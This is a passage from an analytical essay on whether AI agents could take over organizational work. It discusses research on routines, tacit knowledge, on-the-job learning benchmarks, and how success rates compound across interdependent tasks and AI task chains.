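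Cohen and Bacdayan explained this with psychology's distinction between declarative memory, which stores facts and events, and procedural memory, which stores how to do things. Skills in procedural memory fade slowly, and people find them hard to put into words or transfer to a different problem. The researchers argued that the players' behavior fits this description, and concluded that each player stores their own part of the routine in procedural memory. If so, the whole routine exists only in the two players' memories combined. They inferred this from how people played, and other kinds of learning might produce similar behavior.

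In Egidi's replication, 32 pairs played the same 40 hands on computers. The first five deals came up again as hands 26 to 30, so he could measure what the pairs had learned. He compared their moves with those of an artificial player, a set of rules that used all the available information about the cards and the partner's last move. On the first deal, 10 of the 32 pairs made the same moves as the artificial player, and when the deal came up again, 22 did. On the third deal the number rose from 4 to 18, and on the fourth from 11 to 16.

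Practice also caused mistakes. When many hands in a row began with the same card on the Target, the players responded quickly and precisely. If a different card then appeared, errors rose sharply, even when the new hand was easier.

Most pairs nevertheless did not repeat one fixed sequence. In 15 of the hands, players could win in two equally short ways, and most pairs used each about half the time, depending on the cards. The minority that always used the same one made more errors. Egidi concluded that people remember simple rules and use them to work out the sequence each time, rather than memorizing whole routines, which would be too many and too varied. One such rule told a Colorkeeper holding the 2 of clubs to put it on the Target at once, and 95 percent of pairs did so when the cards allowed it without complications. Egidi could not tell whether the players were aware of their rules.

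They were slower to learn to help each other. A player who holds a card the partner needs should usually put it in the Up position, where the partner can take it. But in one late hand, when the Colorkeeper started with such a card, 97 percent of pairs played as though the Colorkeeper had searched for his or her own card instead.

### Whether the competence belongs to the group

When the 3 or 4 of clubs is on the Target, neither player can win alone, however skilled, because one cannot change the color and the other cannot change the number. In that sense the ability to win belongs to the pair, but this follows from the rules and would be equally true of two strangers who had each learned the game elsewhere.

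A stronger claim is that people who practice together acquire an ability they do not take with them when they leave. Swapping partners would test this. If experienced players did much worse with new partners, a good part of their competence would lie in how they had adapted to their old ones. Egidi compared the same pairs before and after practice, so his results cannot separate this adaptation from individual skill. The game is also simpler than most workplaces in that the players share a payoff. Benjamin Coriat and Dosi, commenting in the workshop report, wanted versions in which players also had to divide the gains.

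In *The endogenous origins of experience, routines, and organizational capabilities* (2010), Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss argue that researchers rely too heavily on experience, repetition and observation to explain routines. Such explanations have trouble accounting for where a routine first came from, what people intended by it, and how anyone arrives at new knowledge. Felin and Foss borrow the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument that children seem to know more about language than they could have learned from what they hear. Likewise, they argue, two firms with the same experience may draw different lessons from it, because people interpret what happens and choose what to do. They therefore want explanations of routines to begin with individuals' reasoning and choices.

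This dispute affects what to expect of AI. If routines come mainly from long repetition, a new AI agent would lack them however well it reasoned, but a capable agent could design its own if they come mainly from reasoning and choice.

Several of the researchers they criticized replied. Winter (2011), in *Problems at the Foundation?*, called the critique largely off target, saying it wrongly assumed that behaviorist psychology had shaped the literature and ignored work relevant to its own concerns. Pentland (2010), in *The foundation is solid, if you know where to look*, pointed to theories based on close observation of real routines. Feldman's housing study is an example of such observation, and it shows people constantly interpreting and choosing. Hodgson and Knudsen (2011), in *Poverty of stimulus and absence of cause*, agreed that human agency matters but rejected the choice between agency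 and environment. They argued that people's choices also have causes, including their surroundings.

Both sides can accept that individuals carry out routines. Cohen (2012), who had run the original card game, came to think that the distinctive features of routine action rest on individual habit. Felin and colleagues explain routines by individuals, their interactions and the organization's structure, and do not assume that breaking a routine into smaller parts always helps to explain it. *Dynamics of Performing and Remembering Organizational Routines* describes a computer model that builds routines from the memories of simulated individuals. One of the model's three kinds of memory is transactive memory, which means knowing who knows what. One person can hold this knowledge, but much of it becomes useless when the colleagues it concerns leave.

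The weaker claim therefore seems right. An organization's competence may consist only of what its members know and how they are arranged, but adding up what each member can do alone will not measure it.

### Inheriting a routine or rebuilding it

The coverage premise, that the listed tasks include everything an organization does, is false for a routine like the housing department's hiring. This matters less if an AI that could do the listed tasks could also work out the rest of the routine.

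Egidi's artificial player is a reason to think it might. He derived its rules mainly by reasoning from the rules and goal of the game, and with practice the human pairs came to play more like it. An AI could also learn a good deal from an organization's records. In the last year of her study, Feldman collected 10,000 electronic messages from the housing department, which was increasingly using them to coordinate its work. An AI agent could read them all, which a new employee would be unlikely to do.

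Cohen and colleagues report that simple systems of if-then rules in the 1990s could reproduce a substantial portion of the players' moves in the card game, but that it was very difficult to build one that learned such rules as fast as people did. Cohen thought the comparison unfair because people already knew a lot that was useful in a card game, while the programs usually started from nothing. Like people, today's models start with a great deal of general knowledge, so this result is weak evidence about them.

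The game favors reasoning, however, because its rules are complete and everyone knows them. The housing officials did not know the football schedule mattered until it upset their plans. A well-informed AI might have thought to check it. The AI would have had a harder time inferring from the official hiring process that the building directors wanted varied teams and would go around the process to get them.

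Egidi found that most players did not use all the information they had, and did not expect their partners to. An agent that reasoned well and assumed its partners did too would therefore sometimes misunderstand their moves. To direct a human staff, an AI would have to learn how those particular people work, including their mistakes and workarounds. Gaps in the task list probably matter most here. In an organization without people, copies of a single model could all follow the same rules and would not need to reproduce a routine that people had built around each other. They would still need some of the lessons from the old routine, such as the reason for using two suppliers, and would have to find these in the records or relearn them through their own mistakes.

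For an existing organization, the error in a task count depends partly on how much of its routines people have written down or could explain. The building directors could say why they wanted varied teams, but they might have found it harder to say how they recognized a good team.

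## Tacit know-how: what the task list does not record

Tacit know-how is knowledge that people show by doing something well but have not stated, or cannot fully state, as instructions. Recognizing a good team without being able to say how is an example. The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out an acquaintance's face among thousands but cannot say which features they go by.

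Polanyi also described a way around the problem. The police had begun to show witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. Witnesses could use these to put together a fairly good likeness without explaining how they matched the pictures to their memories. People can therefore sometimes choose among examples to convey what they cannot put into words.

Job descriptions leave out much of this knowledge. Tsoukas (1996), in *The Firm as a Distributed Knowledge System*, borrows the example of a stock controller, whose formal job is to reorder materials when supplies fall to a set level. The controller must also get good value while staying on good terms with suppliers, and try new suppliers without losing the goodwill of the old ones. Someone could add these duties to the list, but a newcomer who read "keep good relations with suppliers" still wouldn't know how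 hard to push a particular supplier on price this week.

Further instructions would help, but they could never be complete. Tsoukas illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. After 1000 the pupil writes 1004, 1008 and 1012, and explains that she took the rule to mean adding 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and so on. The teacher could give her a second rule for applying the first, but she might misread that too.

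Tsoukas concludes that tacit and explicit knowledge are inseparable. People can put tacit knowledge into words if they focus on it, but whatever they write down relies on other knowledge they leave unstated. How much this hinders an AI agent depends on how much of that background it already has. Today's language models have learned from so much human writing that they would rarely make the pupil's mistake, but their training data includes much less about any one firm's suppliers.

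### Why some knowledge stays unstated

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, according to what keeps people from stating it.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, or may not realize that someone else needs it. Software teams, for instance, have many undocumented agreements about how the parts of a program work together. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a coding agent that lacked such knowledge and submitted well-structured code that failed every test. Nothing the agent could observe suggested that it was missing anything, so it had no reason to investigate.

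Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body and brain, and includes skills in procedural memory, like those Cohen and Bacdayan attributed to their card players. Cohen (2012), in *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action*, cites a patient who could not recognize the shape of a stick but could catch it when someone threw it to her. Experienced assembly-line teams place items where their colleagues will need them. Collins's best-known example is riding a bicycle. A rider cannot apply the physics of balance quickly enough to stay upright, but a fast machine could, so Collins did not think somatic knowledge was beyond machines.

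Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in that community. Cycling in traffic requires a sense of what other road users expect, which varies between countries and changes over time. At the wholesale firm, collective knowledge might include knowing when a colleague who marks an order "urgent" really means it. Julian Orr, an anthropologist who followed Xerox's photocopier technicians, found that they relied heavily on stories they swapped about difficult repairs, because the manuals did not cover many of the faults they met.

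People also need to know who knows what. A company directory can list who is responsible for customs paperwork, but not that only a retired manager's former assistant remembers why a shipment once got stuck. Tsoukas cites Edwin Hutchins's research on ship navigation, where team members' knowledge overlapped enough that the team could carry on when some of them were temporarily inactive.

### Moving know-how between people

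Such knowledge is hard to pass on even within a company. In *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996), Gabriel Szulanski analyzed 122 transfers of best practices inside eight companies. He found three main obstacles: the recipients lacked the background to use the practice, people did not fully understand why it worked, and the two sides had a difficult relationship. Managers, by contrast, commonly blamed failed transfers on a lack of motivation.

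If nobody knows why a practice works, even a careful description may leave out the feature that matters most. *Replication as Strategy* (Winter and Szulanski, 2001) examines this problem in businesses that open many similar outlets, such as fast-food chains. It stresses the value of a template, a working outlet that people setting up a new one can inspect and compare with their own when something goes wrong. A template contains details that no one has thought to write down, including some whose importance no one has noticed.

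Some of the obstacles Szulanski identified may be smaller for AI. A model with broad general knowledge will often have the background that a human recipient lacks. But employees may be less willing to explain their work to an AI agent than to a colleague, especially if they expect it to replace them.

### Polanyi's paradox and the reply from machine learning

In 2014 the economist David Autor named the limit that tacit knowledge seemed to place on automation "Polanyi's paradox". Programmers cannot write instructions for a task if nobody can state its rules. This helped explain why computers took over much bookkeeping but little work that required judgment or common sense. Autor's examples included cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl and writing a persuasive paragraph.

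Language models now write persuasive paragraphs, although nobody has stated the rules for doing so. Autor had already identified machine learning, in which a computer infers a skill from examples, as one way around Polanyi's paradox. He also identified another, which is to simplify the surroundings so that a machine needs less judgment, as companies do when they design a warehouse for robots.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI could codify local knowledge that was "previously tacit and inalienable", meaning that nobody could separate it from the person who had it. There is some evidence for this. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) reports that Cho and colleagues found language models can extract useful tacit knowledge from experts' behavior.

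Being unstated is therefore no longer enough to protect a skill from automation. But to learn the skill, an AI needs a record of people using it and some indication of which attempts went well. If it learns on the job, it also has to retain what it learns.

Records are easiest to collect where people already work through computers. *Hivemind* (2026) proposes that AI agents working alongside employees save decisions, reasons and lessons, and share them with other employees' agents. The paper calls these records "residues" of tacit knowledge because they capture only part of it. According to the paper, such a memory can begin to approximate relational knowledge, but not somatic or collective knowledge.

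This seems too pessimistic about collective knowledge, since models have picked up many social conventions from text. Still, some of what a firm's employees know leaves hardly any record. If the buyer at the wholesale firm decides not to press a struggling supplier for a discount, the files show an ordinary order at the usual price, so an AI that learned from them would have no example of the buyer's restraint.

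Feedback is harder to get when running a business than when writing code. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh points out that developers can have a thousand agents attempt the same programming problem in identical copies of the software. Nobody can replay a business a thousand times, and it may take months or years to learn whether a decision was right.

AI agents can learn from clear feedback when they get it. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested agents on 97 banking tasks with simulated customers. The agents had to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents, and they attempted each task four times. After each attempt, an agent with a memory could write down a short rule for similar cases. With Mistral Large, a model that companies can run themselves, an agent with a memory that was told only whether it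 had succeeded had 1.6 times the success rate of an agent without a memory. The ratio rose to 2.6 when the agent with a memory was also shown the correct series of actions after a failure.

The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and they tested it under favorable conditions, with feedback that was always right and tasks that were repeated. Even so, the agent that received corrections solved only 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved, so storing the right answer did not guarantee that the agent would find and apply it.

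### Learning that lasts

An employee who has learned how to handle a customer usually still remembers how a month later. An AI model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds, normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can therefore keep what it learns on the job only in its context, the material it is currently processing, or in notes that it reads in a later session.

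Dwarkesh thinks a major reason AI does not replace more employees is that models do not retain what they learn on the job. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he compares this to teaching the saxophone by having each student play once, then giving written notes on their mistakes to the next student, who has never played. When he wrote an essay with a model, it made good suggestions after he had rewritten some of its paragraphs, but it lost this understanding of his taste when the session ended. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he added that people underrate how many company-specific skills most jobs require.

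The saxophone suits his argument unusually well because playing it is largely a bodily skill. Written notes work better for relational knowledge, such as which customers want a call before delivery.

Agents with fixed weights can also discover rules for themselves. In *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), agents and people played 20 new text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules, five or ten times each. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Between early and late attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 improved by 23 points on a normalized scale, and the best human player improved by 21.6. The human had a higher peak score (84.3 against 80.1) but a lower average (53.5 against 61.0).

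Over a handful of attempts, the best agents learn about as well as good human players. But a job involves thousands of attempts, and an agent doing it has to decide what to keep from them. Summaries can preserve a mistake. In a game about making gems, an agent tried one combination of ingredients that failed, then wrote itself a rule that also excluded a combination that would have worked. With one model, Kimi K3, keeping the full record of earlier attempts worked better than five other methods, four of which turned experience into lessons or procedures.

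However, keeping everything in a model's context takes a lot of memory. Dwarkesh calculates that Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, stores about 320 kilobytes for every token (a word or part of one). At that rate, a million tokens of a firm's history would take up 320 gigabytes. Newer designs need less, but he thinks lasting expertise will require changing the model's weights.

Changing a model's weights on the job already works for narrow purposes. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used Bosch data covering 25 product configurations over five years. Models that kept learning about new configurations without forgetting the old ones cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent compared with other methods. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, learns from more than 400 million requests a day, according to Dwarkesh, but only to predict which edits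 people will accept. One firm's dealings with its suppliers provide far less data.

General agents did not yet learn this way in August 2026, when Dwarkesh published *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. He expects this kind of learning to favor large organizations. A set of weights runs efficiently only when it handles thousands of requests at once, so a single user with a private version might need more than 100 times as much computing power per request. The forty-person wholesaler might therefore have to rely on notes for longer than a large competitor would.

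*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests how far agents can get with notes in professional work, using 120 series of five assignments. In one series, a chip team identifies which bug fixes affect its processor, uses that list to diagnose faults, and finally writes notices for customers. Agents could keep memories and skills from one assignment to the next and revise a failed submission once. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the assignments and completed 23.3 percent of the series.

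These scores understate how well the system did on a typical assignment. An agent had to meet every criterion to pass, and if it failed one assignment, it automatically failed the rest of the series. An agent with a 76 percent chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 47 percent of all assignments and complete the whole series about 25 percent of the time, close to the actual result. The cause of a low score is also unclear. An agent may fail the fourth assignment because it neglected what it learned in the first or because the fourth is hard.

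### Copying what one AI has learned

Tacit know-how can also make a task count understate how close AI is to running organizations. If a skill takes a person six months to learn at work, training a thousand people takes 500 person-years. An AI might have to learn it only once. In his essay on fully automated firms, Dwarkesh imagines a company copying its best engineers with their "tacit knowledge intact", as well as whole teams that work well together. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that successful corporations don't take over every market because they are made up of people and so cannot replicate themselves.

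This is compatible with Dwarkesh's claim that weak learning on the job holds AI back. Copying know-how between AIs is worth little while they learn little on the job. If AI learned as people do, however, its value could jump, because each copy could draw on what all the others had learned. A count of what agents can do today would not reveal this possibility, so it might be right about the current level and still badly understate the pace of change.

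AI models can already use each other's notes. Tablan and colleagues let Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 read each other's accumulated rules. Mistral's success rate was 22 percentage points higher than without a memory, and Sonnet's was about 7 points higher. The researchers also mention earlier work in which a model did worse with another model's memory than with none, because the notes included habits that suited only the model that wrote them.

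Lessons may not carry over between jobs either. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) tested written skills on 382 workplace tasks. The skills raised the share of fully correct results by 2.8 percentage points on average, and one round of refinement added another 5.2. But skills from a narrow range of experience often improved performance in the original setting while worsening it in others.

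Copying should therefore help most where the same knowledge is useful in many places. A chain with a thousand similar shops could use almost everything an agent learned in one, and would get a more exact copy than Winter and Szulanski's template allows. Copying the wholesaler's agent to another firm would transfer its negotiating skill, but the new firm would have different suppliers and colleagues, so much of the agent's collective knowledge, and nearly all its knowledge of who knows what, would not apply.

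### How much tacitness explains

People can easily blame any failure of AI at work on tacit knowledge, since nobody can list what the AI was missing. In *Bounded Rationality and Tacit Knowledge in the Organizational Capabilities Approach* (2002), Nicolai Foss criticized a similar habit in research on firms. He objected that writers used a firm's tacit knowledge to explain which activities it carries out itself and which it leaves to other firms, but specified the link only vaguely. One influential paper had argued that firms have knowledge their contracts cannot express. Foss asked what the contracts could not contain, and why two independent companies with a flexible agreement could not share that knowledge just as well.

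Foss also questioned the assumption that knowledge moves easily within a firm and with difficulty between firms. A business unit may communicate better with a supplier than with its own headquarters. Szulanski's findings support him, since the difficult transfers all took place within companies. Foss did not deny that tacit knowledge exists or matters, but he asked for explanations that start from individuals, as he and Felin later did for routines.

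His criticism implies that anyone who calls a task count too high because of tacit know-how should be able to name work that an agent gets wrong without that know-how but right with it. *PRAXIS* comes fairly close to doing this, because it identifies unwritten agreements behind particular failures. Epoch's tests on its own work are harder to interpret, because a model that fails may lack Epoch's standards or may reason badly about an experiment.

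Guesses about how much missing knowledge matters can be misleading. On the banking tasks that Tablan and colleagues used, the best models succeeded about 25 percent of the time when they had to search for the bank's rules, and only about 40 percent of the time when the benchmark's designers gave them the relevant documents. Most of the failures therefore had some cause other than not finding the rules. These rules were written down, so the result does not measure the effect of tacit know-how. A comparable test would compare an agent's work with and without the fullest briefing an experienced employee could give. Any remaining failures could come from know-how that the employee was unable to state, or from ordinary mistakes that spread from one step to the next.

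## Dependence between tasks: why success rates do not add up

Even a fully briefed agent would make some mistakes. How much they matter to an organization depends on how other people use the agent's work. A wrong answer to a customer may affect only that customer, but a wrong quantity on a purchase order affects the warehouse, the drivers and everyone waiting for the goods.

In 1967 the sociologist James Thompson distinguished three ways activities in an organization depend on each other. Barres and colleagues use the same three to classify tests of AI agents.

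In pooled interdependence, each activity contributes separately to the whole, with no direct exchange between them, as when ten clerks at the wholesale firm answer different customers' questions. In sequential interdependence, one activity's output is the next one's input. The buyer has to order goods before the warehouse can shelve them, and the warehouse has to shelve them before anyone can pack them for delivery.

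In reciprocal interdependence, each activity's output is an input for the other, and both have to adjust as the work goes on. The sales staff need to know the delivery routes before they promise a customer a date, but the planner needs the promised dates to draw up the routes. One large order can make both revise their work several times.

### One mistake in twenty steps

Adding up task scores works for tasks with pooled interdependence. If AI answers each customer's question correctly 95 percent of the time, it will get about 950 of 1,000 questions right, regardless of who would otherwise have answered them. The average describes the typical result well, though it can still mislead if one of the roughly 50 wrong answers loses the firm its largest customer.

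When a job requires every step to be right, its success rate is the product of the success rates of the steps. Suppose filling an order takes twenty steps, a mistake at any step spoils the order, and AI gets each step right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. A task count would put the AI at 95 percent, but it would fill only about 36 percent of orders correctly (0.95 to the twentieth power).

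| Success at each step | All of 5 steps | All of 20 steps | All of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A forecaster who watched only the average would also expect too much progress at first and too little later. If AI improves from 50 to 80 percent at each of the twenty steps in filling an order, the average gains 30 points, but the share of orders filled correctly rises only from almost nothing to 1 percent. When AI later improves from 95 to 99 percent at each step, the average gains 4 points, but the share of correct orders rises from 36 to 82 percent. With twenty steps, the share of correct orders starts to rise faster than the average once AI reaches about 85 percent per step.

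Neither adding nor multiplying success rates works well for reciprocal interdependence. Each time the sales staff and the planner revise their work, they may introduce a new mistake or notice an old one. A task list shows "plan deliveries" only once, however many rounds it takes. Burnham, in *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, compares lecturing and tutoring, which involve similar tasks. A lecturer prepares material in advance, so AI can do several parts of the preparation in a row, whereas a tutor responds continuously to a student, which leaves fewer opportunities to use AI.

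### Errors that cluster and errors that people catch

The 36 percent figure assumes that errors at different steps are independent. They may instead have a common cause, such as an unusual customer whose orders the AI misreads at every step. If all the errors fell on the same 5 percent of orders, the other 95 percent would go through without a mistake, and the success rate for whole orders would equal the average for each step. The actual rate is probably between 36 and 95 percent. On many of METR's two-hour tasks, GPT-5 either succeeded every time or failed every time, which suggests that an AI's errors cluster in particular cases.

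The calculation also assumes that nobody catches a mistake before it spoils the order. Suppose a reviewer checks every step and fixes 80 percent of the errors. The error rate per step then falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the whole order succeeds 82 percent of the time. Replacing the AI with one that makes a fifth as many mistakes would improve the result by the same amount.

People make mistakes too, but firms complete long processes partly because colleagues notice when something looks wrong. An AI agent that joins an existing firm benefits from their checks. In an organization without people, other AIs would have to check the work, and a copy of the same model might misread the unusual customer's order in the same way.

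An agent's errors still compound when it does all twenty steps itself. Barres and colleagues do not count steps within an agent's own task as interdependent, nor the work of other agents it creates, because they want to measure how it deals with separate actors. That definition is sensible for their purpose, but it leaves out these compounding errors.

### Freed time and the tasks that remain

Much work is better or worse rather than right or wrong. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory of production for such work and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his theory, when a product requires many tasks that must all go well, its value depends on the quality of each task multiplied together. As Imas explains, a worker who makes slightly fewer errors at each task is much more productive overall, because the small gains compound.

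In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay for general readers, Gans mentions a manager who spends less time on scheduling and can give more attention to a difficult negotiation.

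In the model as Imas presents it, the quality of a task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. Suppose a worker has eight hours for four tasks, and two hours on a task produce a quality of 1. Output is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1, or 1. If a machine takes over two tasks and does them at a quality of 0.8, the worker can spend four hours on each of the other two and raise their quality to 2. Output is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 × 2, or 2.56. Output more than doubles even though the machine does its two tasks worse than the worker did.

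More generally, if a worker did n tasks at quality q and a machine takes over k of them, output rises when the machine's quality θ satisfies

θ > q × ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

If the machine does two of four tasks, the right-hand side is half the worker's original quality. If it does all four, no worker remains to use the freed time, so the machine has to match the full original quality.

Gans and Goldfarb draw three results from the model. One is that a firm cannot decide about each task separately, because automating one task changes the return to automating the others. If the same machine took over a third task in the example, the worker would have eight hours for the last one and do it at a quality of 4, but output would fall from 2.56 to 2.05. The machine is no worse at the third task than at the first two, but the worker has become much better at it since the machine took over those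 two.

Automation can also come in jumps even if machines improve smoothly. Suppose renting the machine costs 2 units of output per task. At a quality of 1.1, the firm is better off not renting it at all. At 1.2, using it for one task leaves 0.84 units after rent, less than the 1 unit the worker produces alone, but using it for two leaves 1.76. The firm would therefore go straight from automating nothing to automating two tasks.

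The remaining result is that labor income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks people still do become more valuable. In May 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that if AI automated 90 percent of a job, everyone would do the other 10 percent. Gans points out that the remaining tenth could become a better job or a smaller one that fewer people do. Imas stresses that the outcome depends on demand. If workers who each made one calculator a day can now make ten, and customers buy no more calculators than before, the firm needs only a tenth of its workers.

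From these results, Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual exposure indices will overstate how many workers AI displaces when tasks complement each other in this way. Their conclusion is about jobs, but the model also bears on whether AI could do the work alone. A machine with a quality of 0.8 at all four tasks would score 0.8 on average, but its output without the worker would be only 0.41.

The model probably exaggerates how much people gain from extra time. A negotiator who spends four times as long preparing is unlikely to be four times as good, and if the gains are smaller, the machine could compete more easily for the last tasks. The model also describes one worker, not an organization. Autor (2026) says in his lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, that economists so far know almost nothing about whether adopting AI in an organization differs from adopting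 it for single workers and tasks.

### Work that AI does in chains

So far the firm has checked AI's work at every step or not at all. It could also let AI do several steps in a row and check only the last output. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) calls such a run of steps an AI chain and examines when a firm should use one.

Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyzes them, drafts a report and presents it. The firm might have AI find the data, analyze them and draft the report, while the data scientist reads only the draft. The data scientist then has three things to do instead of five.

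A person has to check the end of every chain, even if it has only one step. If the check fails, the AI tries the whole chain again. The expected human time is therefore the length of one check divided by the chance that every step in the chain succeeds:

expected time = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ)

Here t is the time for one check and q₁ to qₘ are the AI's success rates at the m steps. Errors still compound, as in the twenty-step order, but they now lead to repeated attempts rather than spoiled orders.

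Suppose AI succeeds at a step 90 percent of the time, checking each attempt takes 6 minutes, and a person can do the step in 5 minutes. If the firm uses AI for this step alone, it will spend an average of 6/0.9, or about 6.7, minutes on checking until an attempt succeeds, so it should leave the step to a person.

Now suppose the step is next to a chain that AI already completes 80 percent of the time, with an expected checking time of 6/0.8, or 7.5, minutes. If AI does the extra step as part of the chain, the chance of success falls to 72 percent and the expected checking time rises to 8.3 minutes. This adds less than a minute of human time, compared with 5 minutes if a person did the step. The firm should therefore give the step to AI, even though a person would be the better choice if the step stood alone.

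Demirer and colleagues give an example in which the person's advantage is much larger. AI succeeds at the second of three steps only 30 percent of the time. If each step goes to whoever takes less time on it, people do the first two and AI does the third, for a total of 35.4 units of time. Having AI do all three takes 15.6 units, even though it needs about four attempts on average. Most of the saving comes from the first step, which AI nearly always gets right but which takes a person 25 units either to do or to check. When AI does the second step as well, the firm avoids both doing and checking the first.

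But Peyman Shahidi, one of the researchers, told Burnham that a single step that is very hard for AI can undermine a whole chain. If AI succeeded at the middle step only 1 percent of the time, the chain would need more than 100 attempts. The formula also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, but an agent that always misreads a certain customer will fail however often it tries.

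### The same steps in a different order

Because a chain can contain only consecutive steps, the order of steps affects how much AI can do. Demirer and colleagues compare two workflows with the same four steps in different orders. AI succeeds at two of the steps 70 percent of the time and at the other two 30 percent of the time. The steps that are easier for AI take a person 8 minutes to do or 6 to check, and the harder ones take 6 minutes to do or 3.5 to check.

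If the easy and hard steps alternate, the firm does best without AI, and the work takes 28 minutes. This is because even an easy step would require 8.6 minutes of checking on average, slightly more than a person needs to do it. If the two easy steps are next to each other, AI can do both with a single check, which takes 12.2 minutes on average instead of 16 minutes of human work. The workflow then takes 24.2 minutes, and AI does half the steps. The four success rates are the same in both cases, so a count of automatable tasks would be the same too.

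Demirer and colleagues measure how scattered the suitable steps are with a fragmentation index. Part of the index is the number of separate runs of successful steps that the firm should expect, which is the sum of the success rates minus the sum of the products of neighboring rates:

expected runs = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₘ) − (q₁q₂ + q₂q₃ + … + qₘ₋₁qₘ)

For four steps with success rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, this is 2 − 0.91, or 1.09. If the rates alternate between 0.9 and 0.1, it rises to 2 − 0.27, or 1.73, and more runs mean more checks. The full index is just a rough guide to costs, however, because the researchers prove only that it lies between one eighth and five quarters of the lowest achievable cost.

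### Sudden gains from small improvements

As AI improves, the best arrangement can stay the same for a long time and then change. In another of the paper's examples, a workflow has an easy step and a hard one, and AI quality is a number between 0 and 1. AI's success rate is that number at the easy step and that number raised to the eleventh power at the hard step.

Below a quality of 0.5, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 14 minutes. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it uses AI for the easy step, and the time falls gradually to 10.3 minutes. Above 0.92, it chains the two steps, and the time falls to 4 minutes as quality approaches 1. Improving quality from 0.92 to 1 therefore saves more time than all the earlier improvement combined.

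Longer workflows can make this effect very large. Suppose AI does all the steps, succeeds at each one 90 percent of the time, and each check takes a human 6 minutes. The firm then minimizes human time by checking after every nine or ten steps, which takes about 1.7 minutes of human work per step. At a 99 percent success rate, it should check only after about a hundred steps, and human work falls to about 10 seconds per step. The need for human labor falls by about 90 percent, while a task count rises by 9 percentage points.

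This calculation assumes that checking the result of a hundred steps takes no longer than checking the result of ten. That is plausible when the final output makes any failure obvious, as when a program either runs or does not, but much less so for a contract, where a person may have to reconstruct the reasoning behind each clause. Demirer and colleagues note that longer chains would still save time if each additional step lengthened the check, as long as the extra checking took less time than doing the step another way.

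### Where one job ends and the next begins

With enough time, a firm can also change which steps belong to which job. In the long-run version of their model, Demirer and colleagues assume that a worker's wage depends on all the skills the job requires, and that passing work to someone else takes time. A university could pay someone less than a professor earns to wipe the board, but interrupting the lecture to find and instruct that person would cost more than having the professor do it.

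In a numerical example from the paper's first version, dated February 2026, one step requires a skill of 2 and takes 4 hours, another requires a skill of 4 and takes 2 hours, and handing over the work between them takes 5 hours. The cost of a job is its total skill multiplied by its total time. Two specialists cost 2 × (4 + 5) + 4 × 2, or 26, while one person doing both steps costs 6 × 6, or 36. If AI reduces each step to a skill of 2 and a time of 2 hours, two specialists cost 18 and one person costs 4 × 4, or 16, so the firm should merge the jobs.

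AI can also have the opposite effect. Demirer and colleagues do not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower, because AI may both reduce the skills a broad job requires and make work easier to hand over. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, argues that a machine with standardized interfaces tends to split the job it enters, while one that requires the user's knowledge of the context tends to widen it. Splitting a job creates extra work because whoever receives the work has to reconstruct what came before. An AI that only passed on this context better could therefore change who does what without doing any of the listed tasks itself.

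A reader of Gans's essay objected that this undermines the idea of counting tasks at all. An exposure score requires tasks to be stable units, but firms seem to draw the boundaries between tasks to suit how they organize work. Demirer and colleagues partly avoid the problem by treating small steps as given and letting the firm group them. They still assume that the set of steps is fixed, though a thorough redesign of a firm could easily add or remove steps.

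### Whether people already use AI this way

To test three predictions of their theory, Demirer and colleagues combined O*NET's tasks with the exposure ratings from Eloundou and her co-authors and with Anthropic's records of the tasks people use Claude for. O*NET does not include the order in which people do their tasks, so in the first version of the paper they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order.

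The researchers found that the tasks people use AI for tend to come one after another. Runs of these tasks averaged 1.45 tasks, clearly longer than when the researchers shuffled the tasks at random 1,000 times. Most runs were still only one task long, so at best people were using AI for short chains of tasks.

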